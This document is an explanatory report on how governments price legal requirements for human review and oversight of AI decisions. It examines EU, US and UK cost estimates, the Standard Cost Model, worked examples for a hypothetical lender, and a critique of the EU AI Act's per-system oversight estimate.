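# How governments estimate the costs of requiring human review of AI decisions

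## What human review requirements demand, and which official documents price them

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) require a person to oversee, check or reconsider software's decisions about people. Much of the cost of meeting these requirements is staff time. Governments in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom usually publish an estimate of the cost while the law is still a draft. Different offices write these estimates for different purposes.

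At least a dozen US states have used algorithms to decide who is eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. The algorithms wrongly took help away from thousands of people who relied on disability benefits, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs report *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023). In at least one state, applicants who asked how the calculation worked were told that the formula was a trade secret. Human review of these decisions means paying a trained person to read the evidence and work out how the software assessed it, and giving that person the authority to change the result.

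### Review, oversight and proof

This applicant wants human review, in which a person reconsiders one particular decision that an AI system made or influenced. The total cost grows with the number of people who ask for it. Meaningful review, by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to change the decision, also costs more than a cursory sign-off.

Human oversight is broader. A person monitors the system while it is in use and can override or stop it, whether or not anyone has complained. In the Medicaid example, an official might notice that terminations have jumped since the new formula came in, and could switch the formula off. The cost depends on how many systems an organisation runs and how closely it monitors them, and hardly at all on the number of appeals.

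Laws also require audits and documentation as proof of the other two. An inspector who arrives a year later cannot observe whether a reviewer was paying attention, but can read training records, logs, written policies and risk assessments. Legislators can add or remove this duty separately from the rest. When Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, it dropped the annual impact assessments but kept disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement also gives people a right to human review.

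Documents are weak evidence that a person is overseeing an AI system. Companies asked to show who oversees a system tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Bauer (2026) makes the same complaint about the EU's rules in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, arguing that an outsider can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person can still catch a mistake. (Bauer runs a compliance firm, which has a stake in this argument.) The paper cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias, the habit of accepting the machine's output, accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

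The cost of proving compliance therefore depends on what counts as proof. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of tests. At the cheap end, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been trained and that there is a stop button. At the expensive end, researchers watch overseers use the real system for a set period and measure how many bad outputs they catch. Such studies need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and an organisation might have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. At the time of the paper, the bodies that write the EU's technical standards had not settled what counts as proof. Until they do, anyone estimating the cost has to guess which end of the range the law will require.

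### What the main laws require

The oldest of the main provisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still provide human review case by case, at least by letting the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

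The article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank may fall outside it if an employee reviews the score and has a real part in deciding whether to refuse the applicant. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder for lenders in 2023, when it held that a credit bureau's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The text may change. In May 2026 the European Parliament was still working on a separate proposal to amend EU data protection law, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

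The human oversight requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that the law lists as dangerous to safety or rights, such as hiring or credit scoring. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The EU documents of 2021, including the original cost estimates, call the deployer the "user".

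Article 14 governs the design of the system, and so lands mostly on the provider. The people who will oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- halt the system safely.

Article 26 then requires the deployer to find those people, who must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This split affects cost estimates because the provider's engineering is largely a cost per system, while the deployer must pay staff for as long as the system runs.

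Neither article entitles a rejected loan applicant to human review of the decision. Article 14 requires people to check individual results only when a system identifies someone remotely by face or another bodily trait. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work. Article 86 entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to an explanation, but not a review. Deployers have a documentation duty too. Under Article 27, public bodies and firms that score credit must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and the assessment must cover their human oversight measures, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

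As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

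The legislators delayed the requirements partly because of cost. Technical standards and national authorities were late, and the legislators saw a risk of "a significant increase in implementation costs" if they kept the original date. Because of the postponement, nobody can yet measure what complying with Articles 14 and 26 costs in practice.

In the United States, rights to human review start in two states on 1 January 2027. Both states call the software automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but they define it differently. Colorado's definition covers software that only assists a decision, and its duties begin once the output materially influences the result. A person who then loses out on a loan, a job or a public benefit can ask for review by a trained individual who has power to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output".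 The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) grants this right only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the cost of a review helps determine whether a person is entitled to one. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay Colorado's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives the starting date of California's rules, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. People can opt out in certain circumstances, but according to the National Law Review, a business may be able to avoid offering the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can reverse the decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes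 Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* stresses that decisions with enough human involvement fall outside the definition from the start. A Californian company, like a European bank under Article 22, can therefore choose to pay for people before the decision instead of after it, and an estimate that counts only appeals will miss that spending.

### The documents that carry a price

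Three kinds of official document estimate the costs of these duties. A fiscal note is a budget office's estimate of what a bill will cost the government or bring in. An impact assessment is a study of a proposed rule's costs and benefits for business, the public and the state. A paperwork-burden estimate is a US federal document that covers the time people and companies spend supplying information or keeping records.

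| Document | Author | Stage | Whose costs | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal note (US) | The legislature's budget office | While the bill is before the legislature | The government's own budget | Seldom any after passage |
| Impact assessment (EU) | The European Commission | Before the Commission proposes the law | Business, the public and public authorities | An internal scrutiny board beforehand; an evaluation some years later |
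| Impact assessment (UK) | The ministry in charge | Before or alongside the bill or regulation | Business, the public and the state | An independent committee beforehand for larger measures; a later review for many regulations |
| Impact assessment (California) | The regulating agency | Before the formal rulemaking | Business, individuals and the state | The state's Department of Finance beforehand |
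| Paperwork-burden estimate (US federal) | The agency that wants the information | Before the requirement takes effect | Those who must supply it or keep records, plus the agency's own handling costs | White House approval, which lapses after three years at most |

Armstrong and Vivek (2026) published the first version of *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, their cost estimate for Colorado's new law, on 4 May. They labelled it preliminary "due to time constraints" and revised it two days later. The governor signed the law on 14 May.

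The Senate report with the Medicaid example contains a federal counterpart to such a note. The bill in question would have had federal agencies tell people when an automated system helped to make a critical decision about them, and offer an appeal with human review. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prices bills for Congress, put the cost at less than $500,000. That would mainly pay for guidance from the White House budget office and a report by Congress's auditors. There is no line for the officials who would hear the appeals. CBO expected orders that the administration had already issued to satisfy most of the bill's requirements, which places that work in the baseline, meaning what organisations would do without the new rule. An estimator subtracts the baseline, so whatever falls into it costs nothing on paper. (CBO also has to flag bills that impose duties on private companies.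 It found none here, since the bill bound only federal agencies.)

Impact assessments cover more payers and take longer. They commonly estimate the cost of a legal duty with the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies the time needed by the wage, the frequency and the number of organisations affected. In the EU, the Commission does this before Parliament and the Council amend the text, so the figures may describe duties that the final law words differently. California requires an assessment when the expected economic impact exceeds $50 million in the first year, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Assessment* (2024). For the ADMT rules, the agency had outside economists, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), write the *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*.

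Most checking of these estimates happens before a rule takes effect, when a reviewer can test the reasoning but not the prediction. The California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the method that Behnke and colleagues used, but found an error in the percentages. The assessment put the projected $6 billion gain in tax revenue at 0.3 per cent of the state's revenues, which implies that the state collects roughly $2 trillion a year. The gain would actually be 2 to 3 per cent. This correction is useful, but it is not evidence of what a company will spend on reviewers in 2028.

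Among official cost estimates, paperwork-burden estimates come closest to having a built-in recheck. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants ten or more people or businesses to fill in a form, keep records or disclose something must estimate the hours involved and invite public comment. When the approval expires, the agency must estimate again. It doesn't have to measure how long the work actually takes, however, and the estimate covers the records and notices but mostly leaves out the hours a reviewer spends reconsidering a refused loan.

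These documents count costs to different payers, so the same duty can cost nothing in one and millions in another even when both are calculated correctly. California's final figures for its ADMT rules show this difference on a single form, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which the agency signed in August 2025. The economic half puts the cost to businesses at $4.8 billion over ten years. That figure includes cybersecurity audits and risk assessments from the same package of rules, so human review accounts for only part of it. The fiscal half puts the agency's own costs at $44,625 once, for new web forms, and $129,035 in continuing expenses. If the agency spent the second sum every year for ten years, its total would be about $1.3 million, less than a three-thousandth of the cost to businesses.

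The form lists no direct compliance costs for local governments because they do not meet the privacy law's definition of a business, so the rules do not apply to them. A California county that used software to cut off someone's benefits would not owe that person a human review under these rules.

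## How a duty to review becomes a sum of money

To estimate the cost of human review, officials have to work out how many hours of work a law will require. European governments mostly do this with the Standard Cost Model, which was designed to measure the cost of paperwork. Some of its conventions are poorly suited to work such as reconsidering a refused loan.

### From Dutch paperwork to German time tables

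In the early 2000s the Dutch government planned to cut the cost of the paperwork that laws impose on businesses by a quarter, so it needed to know the total. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Frequently asked questions regarding the Standard Cost Model* (2004) put it at €16.4 billion, which meant a cut of more than €4 billion. Other countries developed their own variants of the model. The European Commission's *The EU 'Standard Cost Model'* (2009) traces the common EU version, which draws on those variants, to a proposal of October 2005.

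The European Commission's manual for impact assessments, *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), distinguishes the administrative costs of obeying a law from the adjustment costs. In its example of a law on air quality, a factory incurs an administrative cost when it has to keep a register of its emissions, and an adjustment cost when it has to fit new filters to meet the limit, because the filters change how it operates. By the same distinction, keeping a log of human reviews is an administrative cost, while carrying out the reviews is an adjustment cost. An estimate confined to administrative costs would therefore leave out the cost of the reviews themselves.

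Guidance from the OECD (2014), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers these substantive costs, and the Commission now asks its staff to estimate both substantive and administrative costs. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, still finds the Commission's focus on administrative costs too narrow in schemes such as "one in, one out", under which the Commission offsets new burdens by reducing old ones.

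Germany widened its own version in 2011. Federal ministries must estimate all the measurable time and money that people, businesses and public authorities will spend on complying with a draft law. The instructions are in the federal statistical office's guide, Statistisches Bundesamt's *Leitfaden zur Ermittlung und Darstellung des Erfüllungsaufwands in Regelungsvorhaben der Bundesregierung* (2022). It contains tables of standard office tasks, with a time in minutes for a simple, a medium and a complex case. Three of the tasks resemble parts of a review:

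| Task | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business checks data and entries | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| An authority checks the substance of a file | 8 | 60 | 792 |
| An authority checks results again, for example with a second person | 4 | 60 | 3,030 |

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) used these tables to estimate the cost of the EU's proposed AI rules. *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (Frontier Economics, 2023), prepared for the UK government, then multiplied the resulting minutes by a British wage. A UK estimate can therefore depend partly on how long German offices take to handle forms.

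### The steps

The versions differ in detail, but an official pricing a new right to human review would go through roughly these steps:

1. List every duty in the draft, such as hearing appeals, training reviewers and keeping a log.
2. Work out who must comply, and separate groups that will comply in very different ways.
3. Break each duty into tasks, and estimate how long a "normally efficient" organisation needs for each one.
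4. Multiply the time by an hourly wage, and add anything the organisation has to buy.
5. Multiply the cost of one case by the number of cases a year.
6. Subtract the baseline, and the cost of any old duties that the new law abolishes.
7. Scale the result up from the firms or countries that supplied data to everyone the law covers.

For human review, this comes down to one formula:

**Yearly cost = N × s × (m ÷ 60) × w + S − B**

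- N is the number of decisions a year.
- s is the share of them that a person reviews.
- m is the number of minutes per review.
- w is the hourly wage.
- S is the set-up cost that falls in that year.
- B is the baseline cost of review.

### A worked example

A hypothetical lender makes 100,000 decisions a year with AI software, and 20,000 of them go against the applicant. Reviewers cost €32 an hour, the wage that Renda and colleagues used. Set-up costs and the baseline are zero for now.

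| When a person must review | Reviews a year | Minutes each | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On appeal, if 5% of refused applicants appeal | 1,000 | 30 | €16,000 |
| Every adverse decision | 20,000 | 10 | about €107,000 |
| Every decision | 100,000 | 5 | about €267,000 |

Reviewing every decision costs nearly 17 times as much as reviewing appeals, even though each review takes a sixth as long. If every review took ten minutes, reviewing every decision would cost about €533,000, a hundred times the roughly €5,300 for reviewing appeals.

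The wage matters much less. The German tables list the most senior staff in finance and insurance at €80.90 an hour. At that rate, the appeals would cost about €40,000, still well under half the cost of checking every refusal at €32 an hour. The reviewers of appeals would have to earn over €210 an hour before the two rules cost the same.

The legal trigger, the event that obliges someone to review a case, therefore deserves more attention than the pay scale. Colorado's law requires review on request, as in the first row. A European bank fits the second row if it has an employee consider every refusal in order to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act's two-person check on remote biometric identification is closest to the third row, but with double the staff time.

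### Where the inputs come from

**The number of decisions.** For duties that recur on a schedule, German officials estimate the number of cases by multiplying the number of organisations by the yearly frequency. Appeals follow no schedule, so officials estimate their number from experience. A benefits agency can count its own refusals, but a ministry regulating private lenders has to ask firms and trade associations, or use a figure from a similar law. If nobody knows the number, the Statistisches Bundesamt guide lets the ministry state only the cost per case, or say whether the total has, for example, four digits or seven. Counting a tenth too few decisions makes the estimated cost of review a tenth too low. Past counts may well underestimate the number of AI decisions, because organisations have a reason to make more decisions when software makes them cheaper.

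**The share reviewed.** If a law requires review of every refusal, the number of refusals determines the share reviewed. Under a right of appeal, the share depends on how many people know about the right and use it, which officials have to guess before the right exists. If 10 per cent of refused applicants appeal instead of 5, the lender's cost doubles to €32,000. Appeals would cost as much as a ten-minute review of every refusal if one in three refused applicants appealed.

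Estimates can leave out the applicant's own time. According to the European Commission, countries that use the Standard Cost Model do not count the cost of making a complaint as an administrative cost, because nobody is obliged to complain. If each of the 1,000 people who appeal spends two hours gathering payslips and writing a letter, the estimate excludes those 2,000 hours. Germany counts a little more of people's time. It reports their hours separately and includes the time students spend applying for a grant, which is fairly similar to appealing against a refusal.

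**The minutes per review** are the weakest input. At €32 an hour, the German figures for having results checked again put the cost of the 1,000 appeals at about €2,100 if an official classes them as simple, €32,000 if medium and €1.6 million if complex. The guide tells officials to test the tabulated time against expert judgement and replace it where they have good grounds, but for a new kind of review there may be few experts to ask. The tables cover ordinary office work, such as checking forms, receipts and sums, but not working out why a piece of software rejected someone, so a time from the simple or medium column is more likely to be too short than too long.

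Combining times from different organisations can shorten the estimate further. The Commission's method is to discard organisations whose times are clearly atypical, then take the median or the average of the rest. In a hypothetical group of ten lenders with equal numbers of appeals, nine need 10 minutes per review, and one, which takes on applicants with complicated finances, needs 100. The average is 19 minutes, but the median is 10, so an estimate based on the median misses almost half of the work. Discarding the slow lender has the same effect.

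**The wage** comes from official statistics and is the most certain number in the calculation, though people still dispute it. Businesses told Renda and colleagues that €32 was too low. The researchers replied in a footnote that these businesses operated in the EU's richer economies and that an EU average was reasonable. Frontier Economics chose £30.35 because it thought compliance needs highly skilled staff. A quarter of British science and technology professionals earn more than that. At the exchange rate Frontier Economics used, £30.35 is about €34, only 7 per cent more than the figure the businesses called too low.

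An average wage probably understates the cost of meaningful review, because the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision. The German wage tables place employees with decision-making power in the highest of three bands. In finance and insurance, that band costs €80.90 an hour, compared with a sector average of €54.60.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

An estimate should count only the costs that a law adds. German officials call costs that would arise without the law *Sowieso-Kosten*, or "anyway costs". The Statistisches Bundesamt guide explains them with an imaginary law that requires a smoke detector in every single-family house. Germany has 11.9 million such houses, but if about 30 per cent already have a detector, the law causes only 8.3 million installations. The guide also subtracts the same percentage of new houses each year, assuming that their owners would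 have bought detectors without the law.

The Commission also expresses the baseline as a percentage, called the "business as usual" factor. In its example, a company must report its greenhouse gas emissions under EU law but would have had to report its carbon dioxide emissions under national law anyway. If reporting carbon dioxide accounts for 60 per cent of the work, the EU rule adds the other 40 per cent. Similarly, if the lender already gave 60 per cent of refusals the full ten-minute check, a rule to check every refusal would add about €43,000 in costs instead of €107,000.

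It is hard to establish how much human review already takes place and how good it is. Officials usually ask the organisations concerned or outside experts, and sometimes they look at similar organisations that the law does not cover. The answers may be biased in either direction, since a firm that opposes the law has reason to understate what it already does, and one that wants to look responsible has reason to exaggerate. Officials may also deduct the cost of existing work that does not meet the new duty. If a lender's staff already click "approve" on every refusal after a few seconds, an official who records this as existing human review will treat the new duty as adding no cost, although the law may require different, slower work.

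An estimate can also take its baseline factor from an earlier one. Frontier Economics halved its figure for the EU-style requirements on high-risk systems, from £26,345 to £13,173 per product, because the EU estimate had assumed that earlier laws such as the GDPR had already prepared IT companies for half of the work. Frontier Economics counted every AI developer as an IT company, so it applied the reduction to all of them. Halving the figure changed it far more than the choice of a British wage did.

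### Overheads, lawyers and waiting

The Commission by default adds 25 per cent to the gross salary for overheads, such as a reviewer's desk, computer and manager, while the German guide leaves them out. If the €32 covers pay alone, the Commission's rule raises the cost of the appeals from €16,000 to €20,000. Comparing estimates from different governments therefore requires knowing whether each one includes overheads.

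Legal advice is hard to price. The Commission's method counts outside advisers' fees where these are known. Renda and colleagues list "additional legal advice" among the costs of complying with the EU's requirements, but their total of €29,277 per system includes no money for it. Frontier Economics prices the time needed to read the law. It assumes three minutes per page for the 108 pages of the EU's proposal, which makes 324 minutes, or £164. That covers one person reading the text once, but no advice about what it means for the firm's software. If a refused applicant goes to court, German officials record the judge's time under "other costs", outside the compliance estimate.

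Some of this spending happens once and some of it every year. Suppose the lender pays €50,000 to build an appeals page and train its first reviewers. With 1,000 appeals a year, the first year costs €66,000 and each later year €16,000. A minister could correctly quote either figure, or €26,000 a year if the set-up cost is spread over five years. The German guide therefore reports one-off costs separately, and treats any cost that will predictably recur as a running cost. Training can be both. When Germany required tanning salons to have trained staff, officials counted one course for the existing employees and further courses for new hires. Reviewers also leave and need replacing, so an estimate that treats their training as a one-off is too low. But people get faster with practice, and the Commission asks its officials to consider whether this will reduce costs.

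The estimates rarely include the cost of delay. The Commission has a category for it, "hassle costs", but most of its assessments leave it out because nobody has defined it well, and Renda and colleagues excluded it too. The model counts the minutes someone spends working on a case but not the days the case spends in a queue. A half-hour review is therefore counted as €16 whether the applicant hears back that afternoon or three weeks later, after the flat has gone to someone else. The omission matters most for rules that require a person to look at every decision before it takes effect, because all 100,000 applicants would have to wait for a reviewer, including the 80,000 whose applications the software approved.

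### A cost per system and a cost per decision

Some estimates assign each AI system a fixed amount of staff time instead of counting reviews. The EU's 2021 study, for example, assigned 0.1 of a full-time employee to human oversight. A fixed amount is reasonable for work that doesn't grow with use, such as designing a stop button or writing instructions, and up to a point for watching a dashboard. But reviewing decisions takes more time as the number of decisions grows, so a fixed amount is right only for one number of decisions.

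The next table continues the illustration by comparing a fixed budget of €10,000 per system with the two narrower review rules as the same software handles more applications.

| Decisions a year | Fixed budget | 5% of refused applicants appeal | Every refusal reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | €10,000 | €1,600 | about €10,700 |
| 100,000 | €10,000 | €16,000 | about €107,000 |
| 1,000,000 | €10,000 | €160,000 | about €1.07 million |

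Much of software's appeal is that it can take on ten times the work without ten times the expense, but the cost of human review rises in proportion to the number of refusals reviewed. If the lender keeps its budget at €10,000, it can buy about 312 hours of review a year. At 10,000 decisions, that gives each refused applicant a little over nine minutes, roughly enough for a ten-minute check. The time falls to 56 seconds at 100,000 decisions and under six seconds at a million.

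A fixed cost per system therefore overstates the cost of review for small users and understates it for large ones. Since large users make most of the decisions, the errors do not cancel out when officials add up the costs. An estimate could avoid this by giving two figures, one per system and one per thousand decisions.

### Objections to the model, and the replies

The "normally efficient" firm is hypothetical, and less efficient firms still have to comply. The Commission defends the idea on the ground that an estimate should not attribute the costs of bad management to the law. It also recommends separate calculations for small and large firms where they differ, because small firms often find the same duty more burdensome. This reasoning is fair for filling in forms, where faster is better, but a fast reviewer may not really be reviewing. Someone who upholds every refusal in two minutes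 will look more efficient than a colleague who reads each file for twenty minutes and overturns some refusals.

A related convention has the opposite effect, raising the estimate. The Commission assumes that every organisation complies in full, so that its departments' estimates are comparable. Organisations that ignore the law spend nothing on complying, so the estimate includes costs they never incur.

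Many of the inputs are guesses by experts or by the businesses affected, and the model's defenders do not deny it. The German guide says that the estimates don't need scientific accuracy, and that they should give decision-makers and the public a realistic picture for a reasonable amount of effort. It tells officials to round €123,456,789.01 to €123 million so that nobody mistakes the result for a measurement. Two years after a law takes effect, the statistical office generally asks those affected what it costs them. The Commission claims less for its results, saying that without reliable data or sound assumptions they show only how the options compare in size.

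That last defence works fairly well for human review. In the lender's example, appeals remain the cheapest option even if the official's estimate of how many people appeal is wrong by a factor of five. But the defence justifies only the ranking of the options, so a politician can't rely on it when quoting the €16,000 as the price of the policy.

The most serious complaint is that the model has no place for benefits. The German guide states that the model counts only costs and does not offset them against what a rule achieves. Frontier Economics criticised the EU study for stopping at compliance costs, and tried to model how regulation would also affect consumer trust, investment and prices. The usual reply is that the model was meant to supply only one part of an impact assessment. The Commission does require the rest of the assessment to cover benefits, but those that cannot be quantified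 are described in words, which makes them hard to weigh against a cost in euros.

The Dutch originators did put a number on a benefit, but the benefit came from cutting costs. The Dutch Ministry of Finance cited an estimate, based on calculations from the government's economic forecasting bureau, that reducing the paperwork burden by a quarter would raise GDP by 1.5 per cent. The model treats every hour saved as an equal gain, whether it would have been spent on a pointless form or on a review that found the software had confused two applicants with the same name.

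## The EU AI Act's estimate for human oversight

Renda and colleagues estimated that human oversight under the EU's AI Act would cost €7,764 a year for each AI system. The team, from the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, worked for the European Commission while it was drafting the law. The Commission's *Impact Assessment*, published with the draft in April 2021, reused the figure but assigned the cost to deployers and left it out of the law's total cost.

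The Act still requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The amending law of 2026 postponed this duty, but Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the law's changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time.

### How the researchers reached €7,764

The researchers had no legal text to price. They worked from the Commission's White Paper, a discussion document of February 2020, which proposed five requirements for high-risk AI. Human oversight was one of them, and the White Paper described four forms it could take:

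- A person approves each output before it takes effect. For example, only an official may refuse a claim for social security.
- The software decides at once, but a person can review the decision afterwards, as with a refused credit card.
- A person monitors the system while it runs and can stop it, as with a driverless car.
- The designers build in limits, so that the car stops by itself when its sensors become unreliable.

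Approving every output takes staff time for each one, while a limit built into a car takes hardly any once the car is on the road. Renda and colleagues admitted that this made the requirement's cost difficult to estimate, and that the German time tables did not fit it well. They also said they did not know how many existing systems had too little oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful in each use, or whether companies would have to redesign their systems. Without those answers, nobody could work out the baseline, the hours of work or the engineering cost.

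They assumed that every system would need part of a data scientist's time, some extra software (to detect anomalies, for example) and "extensive staff training". They expressed the data scientist's time in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one employee working full-time for a year.

| Item | Amount | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced data scientist | 0.1 FTE | €6,400 |
| Additional software | One purchase | €500 |
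| Staff time for hiring | 600 minutes | €320 |
| Staff time for software upgrades | 540 minutes | €288 |
| Staff time for training | 480 minutes | €256 |
| **Total** | | **€7,764** |

The last three rows come to 1,620 minutes, or 27 hours, at €32 an hour.

The data scientist accounts for 82 per cent of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of 0.1 FTE. The researchers give no source for that figure and introduce it only as an example, with "e.g.". The salary is also poorly supported. A cost of €6,400 for a tenth of a year implies €64,000 for a full year, which is 2,000 hours at the average wage in the information and communication sector. An experienced data scientist would normally earn more than that average.

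Eight hours of training a year does not seem extensive, since it amounts to one working day for one person or one hour each for a team of eight.

The table also counts hiring as a yearly cost. The researchers mostly ignored one-off costs because they thought estimating them was "almost futile" when neither the requirements nor the testing procedures were settled. This has little effect on the oversight figure, because everything apart from the data scientist adds up to only €1,364.

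To check their numbers, the researchers held a workshop with large and small companies that develop or use AI, and sent out a questionnaire about their assumptions. Several people who run software businesses objected to the assumed wage of €32, which they could judge from experience. But nobody at the workshop had ever complied with these requirements, so the exercise compared the researchers' guesses with those of other informed people. According to Renda and colleagues, companies and certification bodies regarded the estimates as "notional" and expected the real costs to emerge only in the longer term. The researchers do not report separately what participants thought of the oversight figure.

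In the Commission's online consultation on the White Paper, 85 per cent of respondents wanted to make human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI. Some objected that a person would be too slow where a system has to react very fast, as in high-frequency trading or avoiding a car accident. Others warned that human intervention could make the output less accurate. The €7,764 estimate excludes the cost of slower or worse decisions.

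### What a tenth of an employee can do

At €32 an hour, €6,400 buys 200 hours of work a year. (Elsewhere, the study counts a full year as 260 days of 7.5 hours, with no time off for holidays. A tenth of that would be 195 hours.) Renda and colleagues do not convert this into a number of reviews, but if each review took ten minutes, the data scientist could do 1,200 a year, or fewer than five per working day. That would leave no time to monitor the system, investigate anomalies or report them.

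The other 27 hours cover four standard office tasks, none of which is reviewing the AI's decisions: reading up on the duty, an internal meeting, an external meeting and a training course. The researchers counted the German task of checking data and entries 11 times across the other four requirements but never under human oversight.

The hypothetical lender of the previous section, which refuses 20,000 applicants a year, could review 6 per cent of its refusals in this time. It could instead review 400 appeals at half an hour each, but it would receive 1,000 if one refused applicant in twenty appealed. Live monitoring would take far longer, because software that runs day and night operates for 8,760 hours a year. The data scientist could watch about 2 per cent of those hours, and watching all of them would cost about €280,000 at the same wage.

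The next table keeps the researchers' wage and their €1,364 for other costs, and changes only the share of an employee.

| Share of a full-time employee | Hours a year | Ten-minute reviews a year | Yearly cost per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 600 | €4,564 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 1,200 | €7,764 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 6,000 | €33,364 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 12,000 | €65,364 |

There is still a reasonable case for 0.1 FTE, because the AI Act mostly requires oversight rather than review of individual decisions, and an overseer can learn a lot from a sample. If the software gets one decision in a hundred wrong, a random sample of 1,200 should contain about a dozen errors, whether the system makes ten thousand decisions a year or a million. An overseer who can recognise those errors has good grounds to switch the system off.

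Sampling works badly for rare errors. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of 1,200 will most likely contain no errors, but a system that makes a million decisions a year would wrong about 100 people. Those people need someone to review their individual cases, and the €7,764 estimate does not cover that work.

Hiring someone for a tenth of a full-time job is also difficult. A bank with ten AI systems can hire one data scientist to oversee them all, but a firm with a single system will probably give the job to an existing employee, such as a recruiter or a credit manager. This may improve oversight, since a credit manager is more likely than a data scientist to notice that a refusal makes no sense and to have the authority to reverse it. But the manager may also cost more than €32 an hour and would have to put off other work.

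### Five requirements and a €170,000 system

The researchers priced the other four requirements in the same way and added them up.

| Requirement | Itemised staff time | Part-time staff | Purchases | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | – | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €1,190 | €3,200 | – | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | €3,627 | – | – | €3,627 |
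| Human oversight | €864 | €6,400 | €500 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €2,533 | €3,200 | €5,000 | €10,733 |
| **Total** | **€10,977** | **€12,800** | **€5,500** | **€29,277** |

Human oversight makes up 27 per cent of the total, although it has the least itemised staff time of the five.

The €29,277 total is imprecise because it includes only €5,000 for two purchases that Renda and colleagues list under robustness: tests in which specialists try to break into the system, at €5,000 to €10,000, and outside security services, at about €5,000. Counting them separately would raise the total to at least €34,277.

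The researchers then divided €29,277 by €170,000, their assumed cost of an AI system, to get 17 per cent. They converted the €170,000 from $200,000, the midpoint of a range of $100,000 to $300,000 that they took from the websites of marketing and software firms. On the next page they give a range that starts at $6,000. They considered the exact price "of secondary importance" because they had asked experts to judge compliance costs relative to an imaginary system of that price. They wanted a percentage that they could apply to everything Europe spends on AI.

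In the estimate, €170,000 of spending counts as one "unit" of AI. A system that costs €340,000 counts as two units, so its estimated compliance costs double, while one that costs €17,000 counts as a tenth of a unit. This assumes that more expensive systems are more complex and need more work, which is plausible for testing and documentation.

The assumption that compliance costs rise with a system's price is much less plausible for human oversight, because a cheap system can make as many decisions as an expensive one. The researchers' rule allots a €17,000 system a hundredth of an employee's time, or 20 hours a year. This is less than five minutes per working day, even if the system screens every job applicant at a large company.

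The method also has difficulty with software sold to several companies. In the researchers' example, a developer sells one piece of software to three companies for €50,000 each. Their total spending of €150,000 is slightly less than one unit, so the method allows less than 0.1 FTE of oversight for all three together, or about 59 hours a year for each. Yet each company uses the software on different people and needs its own overseer. The developer can write the documentation once and spread the cost over every customer, but each customer's own staff must spend time watching the system.

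The problem arises because the researchers chose not to distinguish developers from deployers. They reasoned that developers would pass their costs on to deployers, so it did not matter who paid first. This is a fair simplification for costs that developers incur, but most oversight costs fall on deployers first, and the estimate does not account for how many deployers there are.

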